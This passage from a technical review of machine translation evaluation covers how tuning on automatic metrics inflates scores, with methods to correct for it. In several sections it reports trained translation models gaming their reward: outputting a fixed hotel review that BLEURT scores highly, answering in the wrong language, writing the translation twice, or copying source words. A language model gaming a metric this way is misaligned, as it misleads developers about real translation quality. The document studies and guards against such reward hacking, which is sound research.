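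WMT has not said which systems or metrics supply its pseudo-references. Drawing them from outside the competition would remove the perfect matches, but a smaller bias could remain because reranking with the same estimator would tend to favour similar wording. The human ratings could be used to check for this bias. If reference-based metrics overrate the systems closest to the source of the references, the metrics' ranking should differ from the contrastive ESA ranking in a consistent direction.

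## Using the same metric for tuning and testing, and correcting for it

In contrast to the WMT competition, Pombal and colleagues kept the translation model fixed and changed only the metric that influenced it. They then tried to correct the distorted scores without human ratings.

### Direct and indirect interference

An automatic score normally has the form M(x, h(x), r), where M is the metric, x the source, h(x) the system's translation and r the reference, if the metric needs one. Under metric interference, some metric M′ has already influenced the translation, so the score becomes

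M(x, h(x; M′), r)

M′ can be M itself or a different metric that shares some of M's errors.

Interference is direct when M′ is used to choose among finished translations, as in QE reranking and MBR decoding. It is indirect when M′ affects the model's weights, through training data selection or preference tuning. Pombal and colleagues expected direct interference to distort scores more, because M then scores the same translations that were selected using M′, while an indirect effect has to carry over from the training data to new sentences. They tested one case of each.

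### Filtering the training data

For the indirect case, they trained Gemma-2B, a small general-purpose language model from Google, on 80,000 translation pairs from a pool of 10 million. One version used a random sample. The other three each used the pairs that one metric (CometKiwi, XCOMET or MetricX) scored highest without a reference translation.

The three estimators selected very different data. Two random selections of this size would share about 640 pairs. The published overlap figures imply that CometKiwi's and MetricX's selections shared about 4,800, but that XCOMET's and MetricX's shared only about 30. Yet XCOMET and MetricX scores correlated at 0.47 on ordinary English–Chinese translations. Moderate agreement over the whole range is evidently a poor predictor of agreement on the top 0.8% of a large pool.

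These are some of the results for English to Chinese:

| Training data chosen by | CometKiwi | XCOMET without reference | MetricX-QE error (lower is better) | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 67.79 | 69.47 | 3.93 | 76.78 | 24.36 |
| CometKiwi | 72.99 | 73.23 | 2.59 | 79.28 | 26.57 |
| XCOMET | 68.54 | 74.75 | 3.30 | 77.51 | 26.13 |
| MetricX | 72.08 | 73.81 | 2.44 | 78.74 | 24.04 |

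Each estimator gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it had selected. But filtering still beat random sampling in 25 of 27 comparisons (three filters, each scored by nine metrics). Pombal and colleagues conclude that filtering works but that interference makes it hard to tell which estimator filters best.

The results for the other three language pairs are less uniform. For these pairs, XCOMET and MetricX, used without a reference, both gave their best scores to the model trained on CometKiwi's selection. In German–English, the models trained on XCOMET's and MetricX's selections each scored worse than the random baseline on eight of the nine metrics, including the estimator used to select their data. An estimator's bias towards its own selection was therefore too small to outweigh large differences in data quality.

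CometKiwi's selection beat random sampling on every metric in all four language pairs and always had the best chrF and BLEU scores. Since those two metrics share no training data with CometKiwi, this is fairly good evidence that CometKiwi was the best filter in this experiment, although no human raters assessed the models.

### Decoding with the metric

For the direct case, Pombal and colleagues used Tower-v2-7B, a translation model from Unbabel, where they worked. They drew 20 candidates per sentence and applied MBR decoding with COMET, BLEURT, chrF or BLEU. The table shows English–Chinese results for the two neural metrics, together with each metric's ordinary correlation with COMET among translations of the same sentence:

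| Evaluation metric | Correlation with COMET | Greedy | MBR with COMET | MBR with BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 1 | 87.22 | 88.38 | 87.06 |
| BLEURT | 0.75 | 72.89 | 72.55 | 74.33 |
| MetricX error (lower is better) | 0.69 | 1.40 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| chrF | 0.67 | 43.23 | 39.75 | 38.91 |
| BLEU | 0.67 | 44.46 | 40.21 | 39.14 |
| XCOMET | 0.62 | 87.27 | 87.95 | 87.61 |
| CometKiwi | 0.56 | 81.23 | 81.95 | 81.65 |
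| MetricX-QE error (lower is better) | 0.47 | 1.34 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| XCOMET without reference | 0.41 | 84.31 | 85.58 | 85.41 |

MBR decoding with COMET raised COMET by 1.16 points and lowered chrF by 3.48. BLEURT also fell with 20 candidates, but that drop is less dependable, because BLEURT was practically unchanged with 50 candidates (72.88) and rose in the other three language pairs. Usually, neural metrics rose together while lexical metrics fell.

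A developer who chose an independent check for its low correlation with COMET would have been misled. XCOMET without a reference has the lowest correlation with COMET, but its scores rose along with COMET's, while chrF has a much higher correlation and its scores fell sharply. A plain correlation does not isolate the error that the metrics share, which selection magnifies. Tan and colleagues kept CometKiwi out of their evaluation, but the learned metrics they used instead still failed to detect the drift from Icelandic into Chinese.

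### Which sentences cause the disagreement

Pombal and colleagues plotted the change in chrF against the change in COMET for each English–Chinese sentence to find out where the averages diverge. They first compared greedy translations from the 7-billion-parameter model with those from a 70-billion-parameter version, an improvement that doesn't use a metric in decoding. The two metrics moved in the same direction for more than 70% of sentences. They then compared the smaller model's greedy translations with its COMET-based MBR translations. The metrics still agreed for about 63% of sentences, but for about a third, COMET rose while chrF fell.

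The share of disagreements increased only from under 30% to about 37%. Their direction changed more, with roughly nine in ten now favouring COMET, so they did not cancel out in the average. Where chrF stayed the same, COMET was almost 2 points higher on average. Between ordinary systems, a COMET gap of that size would mean people almost certainly prefer the higher-scoring one, but Pombal and colleagues warn against this interpretation when COMET has chosen the translations.

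MBR decoding with BLEURT distorted COMET in a similar but weaker way, although COMET was not used in the selection. Average COMET fell only slightly, from 87.22 to 87.06, while chrF fell by more than four points. A metric can therefore overrate a tuned system even when the system's score on that metric goes down.

These plots can't show whether COMET scores are too high or chrF scores too low, and Pombal and colleagues leave that question to future work. But they repeated the analysis with human scores from WMT24 in place of chrF. For English–Chinese, they took GPT-4, which human raters ranked best, and Unbabel's 70-billion-parameter entry, which used COMET for MBR decoding, and compared them with four other systems that had not used COMET. For the same difference in human score, the Unbabel system tended to have a larger COMET advantage over those four than GPT-4 did.

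This is the most direct evidence that the metric overrates the selected translations, but GPT-4 and the Unbabel system differ in more than their decoding. Some of the extra COMET score may come from Unbabel's training. Human ratings of that system's greedy translations would have separated the effect of training from that of decoding.

### Language models as judges

Using a language model as the judge didn't avoid interference. For Chinese–English, Pombal and colleagues applied MBR decoding with two judges: Prometheus 2, an open model trained to grade text, and InstructScore, which is trained to explain the errors it finds. Higher is better in every column:

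| Decoding | Prometheus 2 | InstructScore | COMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 3.54 | −6.07 | 81.58 | 49.80 |
| MBR with Prometheus 2 | 4.06 | −5.99 | 80.78 | 46.99 |
| MBR with InstructScore | 3.66 | −4.86 | 81.00 | 47.24 |
| MBR with COMET | 3.58 | −5.83 | 82.32 | 48.87 |

Each judge gave its best score to the translations it had selected. Each also scored the other judge's selection above greedy decoding, so a developer who tuned on one and tested on the other would have reported progress, even though COMET and chrF both fell. Without human ratings, we can't be sure that the translations got worse, but a higher score from a second judge is clearly weak evidence that they improved.

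The language-model judges that matched human raters well in the 2025 Czech results were larger models, and probably fewer teams had tuned their systems on them.

### Predicting what the score would have been

An ensemble, such as those Kovacs and colleagues used for selection, aims to prevent distortion by changing which translations the system outputs. MINTADJUST, the method proposed by Pombal and colleagues, leaves the translations alone and corrects the affected metric's scores. They tested it on COMET and the Unbabel system from WMT24, as follows:

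1. Take translations from a system that used no metric in decoding. In the main test, this was the Unbabel model with greedy decoding.
2. Score each translation with COMET and with four other metrics: chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX.
3. Train a regression model to predict COMET from the other four scores. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees (here 1,000).
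4. For every translation by every system in the comparison, compute the four other scores and use the model's prediction instead of the actual COMET score.

Suppose greedy translations with a certain combination of the four scores have an average COMET of 87. If an MBR translation has the same four scores but a COMET of 89, MINTADJUST replaces the 89 with about 87, treating the extra 2 points as a result of the selection.

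The method's prediction will still be too high, because the other learned metrics also rise when COMET chooses the translations. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this but expect that combining many metrics will dilute their separate biases. The correction can also err in the other direction, removing a real gain when a translation is better in a way that only COMET detects.

### Testing the correction

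Pombal and colleagues measured success with soft pairwise accuracy (SPA), which the WMT metrics task also uses. For each pair of systems, one significance test uses the human scores and another uses the metric. Each gives a p-value that is near 0 if the first system is clearly better, near 1 if the second is clearly better, and around 0.5 if the scores can't separate them. SPA is the average over all pairs of

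1 − |p_human − p_metric|

so it rewards a metric both for the right order and for the right degree of confidence. For example:

| p from human scores | p from the metric | Contribution to SPA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

In the second row, the metric ranks the systems correctly but with far too much confidence. In the third, it ranks them incorrectly, but SPA penalises it less because neither test finds much of a difference. Ordinary pairwise accuracy would count the second row as correct and the third as wrong.

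The next table gives average SPA over 11 language pairs, counting only comparisons that include the Unbabel system. The "strong" column limits these to comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Score | All opponents | Strong opponents |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.5958 | 0.4556 |
| CometKiwi | 0.8219 | 0.6476 |
| XCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
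| AutoRank, from the four metrics above | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| COMET, corrected by MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

Over all opponents, the correction raised average SPA by only 0.0001, but individual language pairs changed more. SPA improved in seven pairs, including English–Japanese (from 0.548 to 0.602), and fell from 0.814 to 0.715 in English–Ukrainian. Without that pair, the average gain would have been about 0.01.

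Among strong opponents the gain was 0.0071, but about 60% of that came from Japanese–Chinese, and six of the eleven language pairs did not change. In Japanese–Chinese, SPA rose only from 0.218 to 0.266, so the corrected scores still mostly did not match the human ratings. With two or three strong opponents per language pair, this column is based on 32 comparisons. This evidence is too weak to establish that MINTADJUST improves the ranking of the best systems.

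More surprisingly, uncorrected COMET did slightly better than every metric that had not influenced the Unbabel system's decoding. The standard advice to switch to a different metric would therefore not have helped here. This supports the claim that the learned metrics share errors, but it may also mean that interference seldom changed the ranking of the systems.

Pombal and colleagues also compared pairs of single translations, counting how often each metric picked the one that human raters scored higher. MINTADJUST and uncorrected COMET did about equally well across all opponents (49.56% and 49.55%), and MINTADJUST did better against strong ones (45.5% against 44.6%). The percentages are below 50% partly because, when raters gave both translations the same score, a metric was right only if its own scores were exactly equal.

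### Choosing the other metrics

The choice of metrics mattered more than the decision to correct. The next table shows SPA over all opponents for different sets of metrics. The "simple average" is the mean of the rescaled metric scores for each translation and involves no learning. The other two columns show versions of MINTADJUST trained on translations from different sets of systems.

| Metrics used | Simple average | Trained on Unbabel's greedy output | Trained on all other systems |
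|---|---|---|---|
| The four in the main test | 0.8190 | 0.8278 | 0.8347 |
| All eight besides COMET | 0.8334 | 0.8356 | 0.8356 |
| Reference-based only | 0.8457 | 0.8512 | 0.8656 |
| Quality estimators only | 0.8199 | 0.8199 | 0.8199 |
| Neural only | 0.8199 | 0.8225 | 0.8236 |
| Lexical only | 0.5605 | 0.6074 | 0.6505 |

The reference-based set did best. It combines BLEU and chrF, which fall on MBR output, with BLEURT, XCOMET and MetricX, which mostly rise, so the opposite errors of the two groups may partly cancel. Quality estimators alone gave no improvement over XCOMET or AutoRank. A simple average of the reference-based metrics reached 0.8457, well above uncorrected COMET, so nearly half of the best version's gain did not require a learned correction.

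The version of MINTADJUST trained on all other systems did at least as well as the one trained on Unbabel's greedy output. This matters because competition organisers rarely have the greedy version of an entry. But the best result, 0.8656, is the highest of 18 versions tested on the same data, so the method would probably score lower on new data.

Relying on references also causes problems when the references contain errors. The *REBEAL* benchmark puts seven kinds of error into references and tests eight widely used metrics. None of the metrics detected a wrong name in the reference, and such errors reversed the order of up to 8 of 36 system pairs. A correction that learns from reference-based metrics would have the same weakness.

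### Correcting the metric with human ratings

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) accept that the metric is biased and use human ratings of a sample of segments to remove the bias. Their method, prediction-powered evaluation, estimates how far apart two systems' scores would be if people rated every segment.

Both systems translate the same segments, and people rate both translations for some of them. Let H be the average human score of A minus that of B on the rated segments. Let F_rated and F_unrated be the same difference in metric score on the rated and unrated segments. The estimate is

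H + λ · (F_unrated − F_rated)

where λ converts metric points into human points. The metric doesn't contribute its overall verdict on A and B, only an adjustment for a sample of rated segments that happens to be unusually kind to one system.

Take an invented case in which A's developers tuned it on the metric and people rated 100 of 1,000 segments:

| Segments | Human score, A minus B | Metric score, A minus B |
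|---|---|---|
| 100 rated | −0.5 | +3.4 |
| 900 unrated | not available | +3.0 |

With λ = 0.5, the estimate is −0.5 + 0.5 × (3.0 − 3.4) = −0.7. A is about 3 points ahead on the metric but behind on the estimate. The estimate is slightly lower than the human average because A's metric lead was slightly larger on the rated segments than on the rest. If tuning had added another 10 points to every metric score for A, both metric differences would rise by 10 and the estimate would still be −0.7.

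The best value of λ depends on how closely the metric differences follow the human ones. If they are unrelated, λ is 0 and the estimate is simply the human average. Otherwise, the metric reduces the variance of the estimate by the fraction

U/(L + U) · ρ²

where L is the number of rated segments, U the number of unrated ones and ρ the correlation between the human and metric differences. With 100 rated segments, 900 unrated ones and ρ = 0.4, the reduction is 0.9 × 0.16 = 14.4%. Human ratings alone would need about 117 rated segments to be as precise.

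Real savings are similar. Assuming many more unrated segments than rated ones, Gao and colleagues found that the best metric saved between 9% and 19% of the human ratings on five datasets from WMT22 and WMT23, so most of the ratings were still needed. BLEU saved about 1% in English–German.

The correction has a much larger effect on reliability. Gao and colleagues computed 95% confidence intervals for the difference between systems. With only GEMBA, a language-model judge, the intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Combining GEMBA with human ratings brought this close to 95% and gave narrower intervals than human ratings alone.

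SPA is a poor guide to which metric will save the most ratings. In English–Chinese data from 2023, Prism-src saved 7.4% of ratings with an SPA of 0.549, lower than a baseline of random scores, while XCOMET-XL saved 4.4% with an SPA of 0.876. A metric that consistently scores the wrong systems higher can still show on which segments one system does unusually well, and human ratings correct this bias. Gao and colleagues also regard SPA as only a heuristic, because p-values do not measure the size of a difference.

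### When the estimate stays unbiased

Gao and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, provided that the average metric difference is the same, apart from chance, on rated and unrated segments. The proof holds even if the metric is inaccurate or has influenced the systems. They report no separate test on metric-optimised systems, but three conditions follow from the proof.

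First, the rated segments must be a random sample of the test set. Segments chosen because they have the highest metric scores, or because two metrics disagree on them, would not represent the unrated segments.

People must also rate the tuned system's own translations. Suppose the ratings in the example were collected before A's developers switched on QE reranking, which then added 2 points to A's metric scores without improving the translations. The unrated difference would rise to 5.0 while the rated one stayed at 3.4, so the estimate would be −0.5 + 0.5 × 1.6 = +0.3, wrongly putting A ahead. After each change to the system, people therefore need to rate its translations again, or at least the ones that changed.

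The remaining condition concerns λ, which developers in practice estimate from the same ratings, so the guarantee holds only approximately and requires a reasonably large sample. In simulations with 20 rated segments, a standard significance test that should give false positives 5% of the time gave them up to 12.3% of the time. A permutation test, which repeatedly flips the signs of the differences at random to see how large a gap chance can produce, stayed at about 5%. Gao and colleagues also recommend having people rate the same segments for both systems, because using different segments increased the variance in nearly every comparison.

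Optimisation can still make the method less efficient. If tuning lowers the correlation ρ from 0.4 to 0.2, the reduction in variance in the example falls from 14.4% to 3.6%, and the developer needs almost as many ratings as without a metric. The proof allows any metric, so using corrected scores from MINTADJUST might recover some of this loss, though nobody appears to have tried the combination. A developer who compares many versions of a system and keeps the one with the best estimate is again selecting partly for luck, so the final version needs ratings that weren't used to choose it.

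## Training translation models against a quality estimator

MINTADJUST and prediction-powered evaluation correct the scores of a finished system. Those scores may be much more distorted if the metric was also used to train the system. Unlike reranking, training makes the model produce more of whatever the metric scores highly, so a flaw in the metric can affect all of the model's output.

The earlier calculation with rare, high-scoring flaws shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose 0.5% of a model's translations have such a flaw. A developer samples eight translations per sentence, keeps the one with the highest score, trains the model on those selected translations, and repeats the process. If the model learned to reproduce the selected translations exactly, the flawed share would rise to 1 − (1 − 0.005)⁸ = 3.9% after one round, 27% after two and 92% after three. Three rounds of choosing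 from eight are equivalent to choosing once from 8³ = 512. Real models don't reproduce their training data this exactly, but repeated training can still produce failures that a single small sample would rarely contain.

### Strings that score well against any reference

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small translation models against six metrics, one at a time. For each source sentence, the model generated 12 translations, the metric scored them (usually against the human reference), and training made the higher-scoring ones more probable.

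The English–German model trained on BLEURT learned to output a long, clumsy German hotel review that praises the location and the staff. Two nearly identical versions of the review made up 1,075 of the 3,003 test outputs. A reference-based metric should score an unrelated sentence badly, but the review scored 0.87 when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a" and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you." Greedy translations in the study by Kovacs and colleagues averaged 0.77.

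The next table shows how the English–German scores changed relative to the model before this fine-tuning. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative. UniTE is another learned metric, with the same base model as COMET.

| Metric used in training | That metric | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | −3.0% | +13.4% |
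| UniTE | +19.1% | −31.7% | −11.5% | +2.7% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −107% | −435% |

The collapse from training against BLEURT would have been visible in any of the other metrics. The results for COMET and UniTE are harder to interpret, because the fall in BLEU could mean worse translations or just different wording.

Yan and colleagues attribute the hotel review to the parallel training texts, which contain many similar reviews and so make such sentences easy for the model to generate. They suspect that BLEURT's training data has the same bias. Training on BARTScore, which measures how probable a text is under a language model, produced long repetitions of "Mallorca!" in German–English translation.

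Combining BLEURT with BERTScore or COMET in training prevented the collapse. Yan and colleagues measured the variety of the outputs by their entropy, which was 6.58 bits with BLEURT alone, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences. With either combination, the entropy was 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 outputs, so the model practically never repeated itself. They acknowledge that their approach finds a defect only when metrics disagree, so it would miss one that all the metrics share.

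### Quality estimators as rewards

In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models on source sentences alone, using quality estimators as the reward. Their method, RAFT, is the repeated selection described above. The model generates eight translations for each of 1,024 sentences, trains on the best one for each sentence, then repeats the process. They applied RAFT to the language model LLaMA-2-7B and the translation model NLLB-1.3B, each with three estimators, on high-resource and low-resource language pairs.

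With COMET-QE-DA, a version of COMET-QE, the reward rose while BLEURT fell in three of the four combinations of model and language group, which He et al. call overoptimisation. In the outputs they read, the most common errors were translations that were the wrong length or in the wrong language. Both were rare early in training but could increase sharply later. In one Chinese–English example, the correct translation, "The rule of drinking Red Label Whisky:", scored 2.84, while a version that added five invented tips on responsible drinking scored 5.60 and a German version scored 4.58.

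Their remedy, RAFT+, checks each candidate with two rules. If the ratio of its length to the source's length is outside an accepted range, or a language detector finds the wrong language, its reward becomes minus infinity, so the model never trains on it. The results for NLLB on the low-resource pairs show the effect:

| Direction | COMET: before | RAFT | RAFT+ | BLEURT: before | RAFT | RAFT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
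| English to Ukrainian | 83.1 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| Ukrainian to English | 71.1 | 64.7 | 77.7 | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 73.2 | 70.5 | 83.1 | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 57.3 | 73.8 | 72.0 | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 |

For Czech–Ukrainian translation, COMET scored the collapsed model above both the original and the repaired one, even though COMET compares output with a reference translation. He et al. found severe wrong-language errors in the collapsed models' output and suggest that COMET may share the reward estimator's weakness in handling such errors.

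BLEURT scores revealed the failure here, although BLEURT had itself failed badly as an optimisation target in the earlier study. A metric can therefore be useful for checking one system even if it is a disastrous target for another. He et al. also warn that their rules catch only easily detected errors, so the rules would miss invented content of normal length.

### Preference tuning

*Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef et al., 2024) compared a form of preference tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on high-quality translations. Preference tuning did better on the metric used to rank the preference pairs, but other metrics could disagree about the result. The main disagreement was between neural and lexical metrics.

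Using only the model's own translations as candidates worked about as well as adding translations from other systems, and the metrics agreed better on the result. This may be because translations from different systems differ in style as well as quality, so the model may learn to imitate the style that the metric favours.

### Flaws in MetricX and xCOMET

Newer estimators still have the weaknesses that He and colleagues found. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, wanted to improve translation into languages with few parallel texts, which leaves a reference-free estimator as the obvious reward. They chose the largest version of MetricX-24. The next table gives its scores for some faulty translations, on a scale from −25 to 0 where 0 is perfect:

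| Subject and intended direction | Wrong language | Source paraphrased, not translated | Added content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnastics, English to Chinese | −2.36 (Korean) | −3.08 | −2.05 |
| Doorbell company, English to Chinese | −3.59 (Japanese) | −0.66 | −3.70 |
| Tuberculosis, English to Spanish | −1.85 (Portuguese) | – | −3.11 |
| Workplace rules, French to German | −0.35 (Italian) | −0.37 | −0.29 |

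MetricX deducted less than 5 points, the penalty for one major MQM error, from each of these. xCOMET also gave the Korean version of the gymnastics sentence 97.90 out of 100. Liu and colleagues picked these examples to illustrate the problem and don't list scores for correct translations of the same sentences, so the table doesn't show how often a faulty translation would outscore a correct one.

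When trained on the estimator alone, a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, exploited a different weakness by learning to write its translation twice. It did this in every case, but larger models did not. MetricX receives the texts joined into a single input, with or without a reference, and Liu and colleagues believe that it treated the second copy as a reference that matched the translation perfectly.

### A reward with checks on language and coverage

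Liu and colleagues' method, WALAR, adds two checks to the estimator. A translation in the wrong language gets −25. Any other translation gets

reward = MetricX score + 20 × F1

where F1 measures how well the words of the translation match those of the source. An embedding model turns each word into a vector, and the method links two words if their vectors are similar enough in both directions. Precision is the number of links divided by the number of words in the translation, and recall is the same number divided by the number of words in the source. F1 combines the two and simplifies to 2 × links / (source words + translation words). Added content lowers precision, and omissions lower recall.

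Here is an invented example with a ten-word source:

| Translation | Words | Links | F1 | MetricX | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close and correct | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | −3.0 | 15.0 |
| Freer and correct | 8 | 6 | 0.67 | −1.0 | 12.3 |
| With an added clause | 16 | 9 | 0.69 | −2.0 | 11.8 |
| Wrong language | 10 | 9 | 0.90 | −0.5 | −25.0 |

MetricX alone would rank the wrong-language version first and the close translation last, whereas the full reward swaps the two.

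Training uses GRPO, which compares several translations of the same source. It subtracts the group's average reward from each translation's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Translations with a positive result become more probable. In the example, the results are about +0.7 for the close translation, +0.5 for the freer one, +0.5 for the one with the added clause and −1.7 for the one in the wrong language. The large penalty for the wrong language leaves the other three with similar positive results, so training would initially strengthen the version with the added clause too. Without the wrong-language version in the group, the version with the added clause would get −0.9 and the close translation +1.4. The language check therefore has the most influence at first, and the word-alignment score matters more once wrong-language output becomes rare.

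### Results with and without the checks

Liu and colleagues trained three language models with this reward. They tested them on FLORES-101, a set of sentences available in 101 languages, in 1,414 directions. They also trained LLaMAX3-8B, a multilingual language model, with parts of the reward left out. The xCOMET scores below use a reference, and each wrong-language translation gets the minimum score. spBLEU is a version of BLEU that uses the same word pieces for all languages. Both scores are for translation from the seven main test languages into all the others:

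| Reward | Wrong language | Length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 | 65.73 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 | 70.84 |
| Full reward | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 | 70.25 |
| *Human reference* | 0% | 62.0 | – | – |

When MetricX was the only reward, the model largely stopped translating into the requested language. Its outputs were short, but they may not have omitted anything, because the same content can take fewer tokens in some languages than in others.

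The language check fixed this problem but left the model's translations too long. xCOMET was five points higher than before training, while spBLEU was three points lower. Adding word alignment brought the length close to that of the references and raised spBLEU by almost six points, but xCOMET fell slightly. Liu and colleagues write that the full reward did best on both metrics, but their figures contradict this. The disagreement between the metrics matters because a developer choosing by xCOMET would have left out the word-alignment check, whereas the length figures support spBLEU in this case.

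Liu and colleagues also tried different weights for word alignment, with these average results on validation data:

| Weight | spBLEU | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.88 | −4.38 | 73.58 |
| 5 | 18.32 | −4.82 | 73.99 |
| 10 | 19.21 | −5.17 | 73.44 |
| 20 | 19.71 | −5.27 | 72.53 |
| 25 | 16.66 | −5.35 | 71.09 |

A weight of 5 gives the best xCOMET score and about 80% of the gain in spBLEU. Liu and colleagues chose a weight of 20 because they trusted spBLEU more, arguing that their training could have inflated the neural metrics.

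They also compared reinforcement learning with a simpler method, which trained LLaMAX on the highest-reward translation out of 32 for each sentence. On average over the main test, the simpler method achieved 70% of reinforcement learning's gain in spBLEU but only 36% of its gains in xCOMET and MetricX. Most of the additional improvement from reinforcement learning therefore appeared only in the learned metrics. Reinforcement learning may have improved meaning in ways that word overlap does not measure, or it may have pushed the model further towards biases that MetricX and xCOMET share.

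After training, LLaMAX matched NLLB-1.3B on xCOMET (71.34 against 71.24) but remained far behind on spBLEU (19.49 against 24.32). The gap could come from overoptimisation or from the many other differences between the two models.

### The word-alignment check as a target

The word-alignment score is a structural measure closely related to the alignment density used to measure literalness. Liu and colleagues introduced it to limit exploitation of MetricX, but raising it also increases the model's reward, so training optimises for it too.

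The translation model can exploit the quality estimator by copying words from the source. A copied word has almost the same vector as the original, so the estimator links the two even though nothing has been translated. Liu and colleagues found that this could lead to mixed-language output after training. Their language detector, GlotLID, often missed the mixing, presumably because most of the sentence was still in the right language.

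They therefore added MaskLID, a tool that finds and removes passages in another language before the language check and the word alignment. If a ten-word translation has ten links, two of them from copied words, its F1 is 1.0. Removing the copied words leaves eight links between ten source words and eight translated ones, so F1 falls to 16/18 = 0.89 and the reward drops by 2.2 points. The published error rates cover wrong-language output and length but not mixed-language text, so they do not measure how completely MaskLID solved the problem.

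Translating more literally is a less obvious way to raise the score. In the invented example, MetricX scored the freer translation 2 points higher, but word alignment scored the more literal one 4.7 higher. In the idiom tests, the larger MetricX-24 models were among the few estimators that scored idiomatic translations above literal ones, but the added alignment check could cancel that advantage. Liu and colleagues did not measure whether their models became more literal.

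The results at a weight of 25 may indicate overoptimisation of the check itself, since all three metrics were worse than at 20 and spBLEU fell by three points. But a single unlucky training run could produce the same pattern. The check also limits which languages can benefit directly from training, because it needs text with separate words. Liu and colleagues therefore left out target languages written without spaces, except Chinese.

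### Averaging two estimators

Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, used no such rules. They trained two sizes of NLLB with GRPO to translate from English into 13 languages, using the average of CometKiwi and LaBSE as the reward. LaBSE turns sentences from many languages into vectors, and its score is the similarity between the source's vector and the translation's.

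LaBSE and CometKiwi scores correlated at 0.528 on 5,060 translations into four of the languages. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues conclude that the two scores capture different aspects of quality. This correlation is weak support for combining them, because it was calculated across different sentences and languages, whereas GRPO compares translations of the same sentence. Noise in one of the scores can also produce a moderate correlation. In a test with six translations of graded quality per sentence, LaBSE scores matched the intended order in Yoruba more closely than CometKiwi scores did (absolute correlations of 0.94 and 0.81).

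Neither LaBSE nor CometKiwi receives the target language as an input. LaBSE aims to give a sentence and its translation similar vectors whatever their languages, so it would give a copy of the source a perfect score. Even so, chrF++ improved for all 13 languages in the main experiment. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, and penalising departures from the original model made almost no difference. They infer that training so few weights already kept the model close to the original.

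Tibetan was the exception in a longer training run, where its chrF++ fell from more than 20 before training to below 2. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Late in training, all the translations of a sentence had almost the same reward, so tiny differences had a large influence. Their version adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation to limit this. Even so, if half the rewards are 0.8001 and half are 0.7999, the normalised rewards are ±0.5, compared with almost ±1 for rewards of 0.9 and 0.7. Stopping training earlier prevented the fall, which a more accurate estimator might not have done.

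### Ranking the translations together

Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, used a reward model that reads all the translations of a source together, compares them in writing, ranks them and then assigns scores. An ordinary language-model judge scores each translation separately and often gives several the same top mark, which gives GRPO no signal for choosing between them. They trained their model on Chinese–English translations that Gemini 2.5 Pro had ranked.

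They report that the new model ranked translations correctly in 64.4% of pairs on average, against 60.2% for the largest CometKiwi. Its lead comes from one test, a set of difficult idioms and slang where the task was to prefer an expert's translation to a machine translation. The new model scored 73.9% on that test and CometKiwi scored 46.7%. On the five datasets with human ratings, CometKiwi did better on four and averaged 62.8%, against 62.5% for the new model. Yang and colleagues had used BLEURT to choose the best of four machine translations for each pair in the idiom and slang test, which may have put a related metric such as CometKiwi at a disadvantage.

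They then used several reward models to train the same 7-billion-parameter language model. The "judge" columns give scores from another language model, gpt-oss-120b:

| Reward | Chinese to English: BLEURT | Judge | English to seven European languages: BLEURT | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.07 | 85.50 | 57.14 | 65.71 |
| BLEURT | 68.71 | 88.21 | 66.55 | 82.00 |
| CometKiwi | 68.69 | 88.78 | 61.44 | 75.40 |
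| Language model, separate scores | 68.63 | 89.01 | 27.53 | 8.15 |
| Language model, joint ranking | 67.41 | 89.85 | 64.65 | 83.86 |

When each translation was scored separately, the model learned to answer in English whatever the target language. The reward would have looked excellent in a test on Chinese–English alone, because English was the correct output there. Joint ranking avoided this failure, probably because a translation in the right language made the others look wrong by comparison. It may work less well if every translation in the group is in the wrong language, because one of them must still rank first. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for groups in which all the translations are poor.

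### Independence of the evaluations

All four studies that trained on estimators or reward models used at least one evaluation metric that was closely related to the reward:

| Study | Reward | Related evaluation | More independent evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | COMET-QE or UniTE | COMET | BLEURT |
| Liu and colleagues | MetricX, word alignment, GlotLID | MetricX, xCOMET, GlotLID | spBLEU, Gemini 3 Flash |
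| Garcia-Estrada and colleagues | LaBSE, CometKiwi | COMET | chrF++, BERTScore |
| Yang and colleagues | model trained on Gemini's rankings | other language-model judges | BLEURT |

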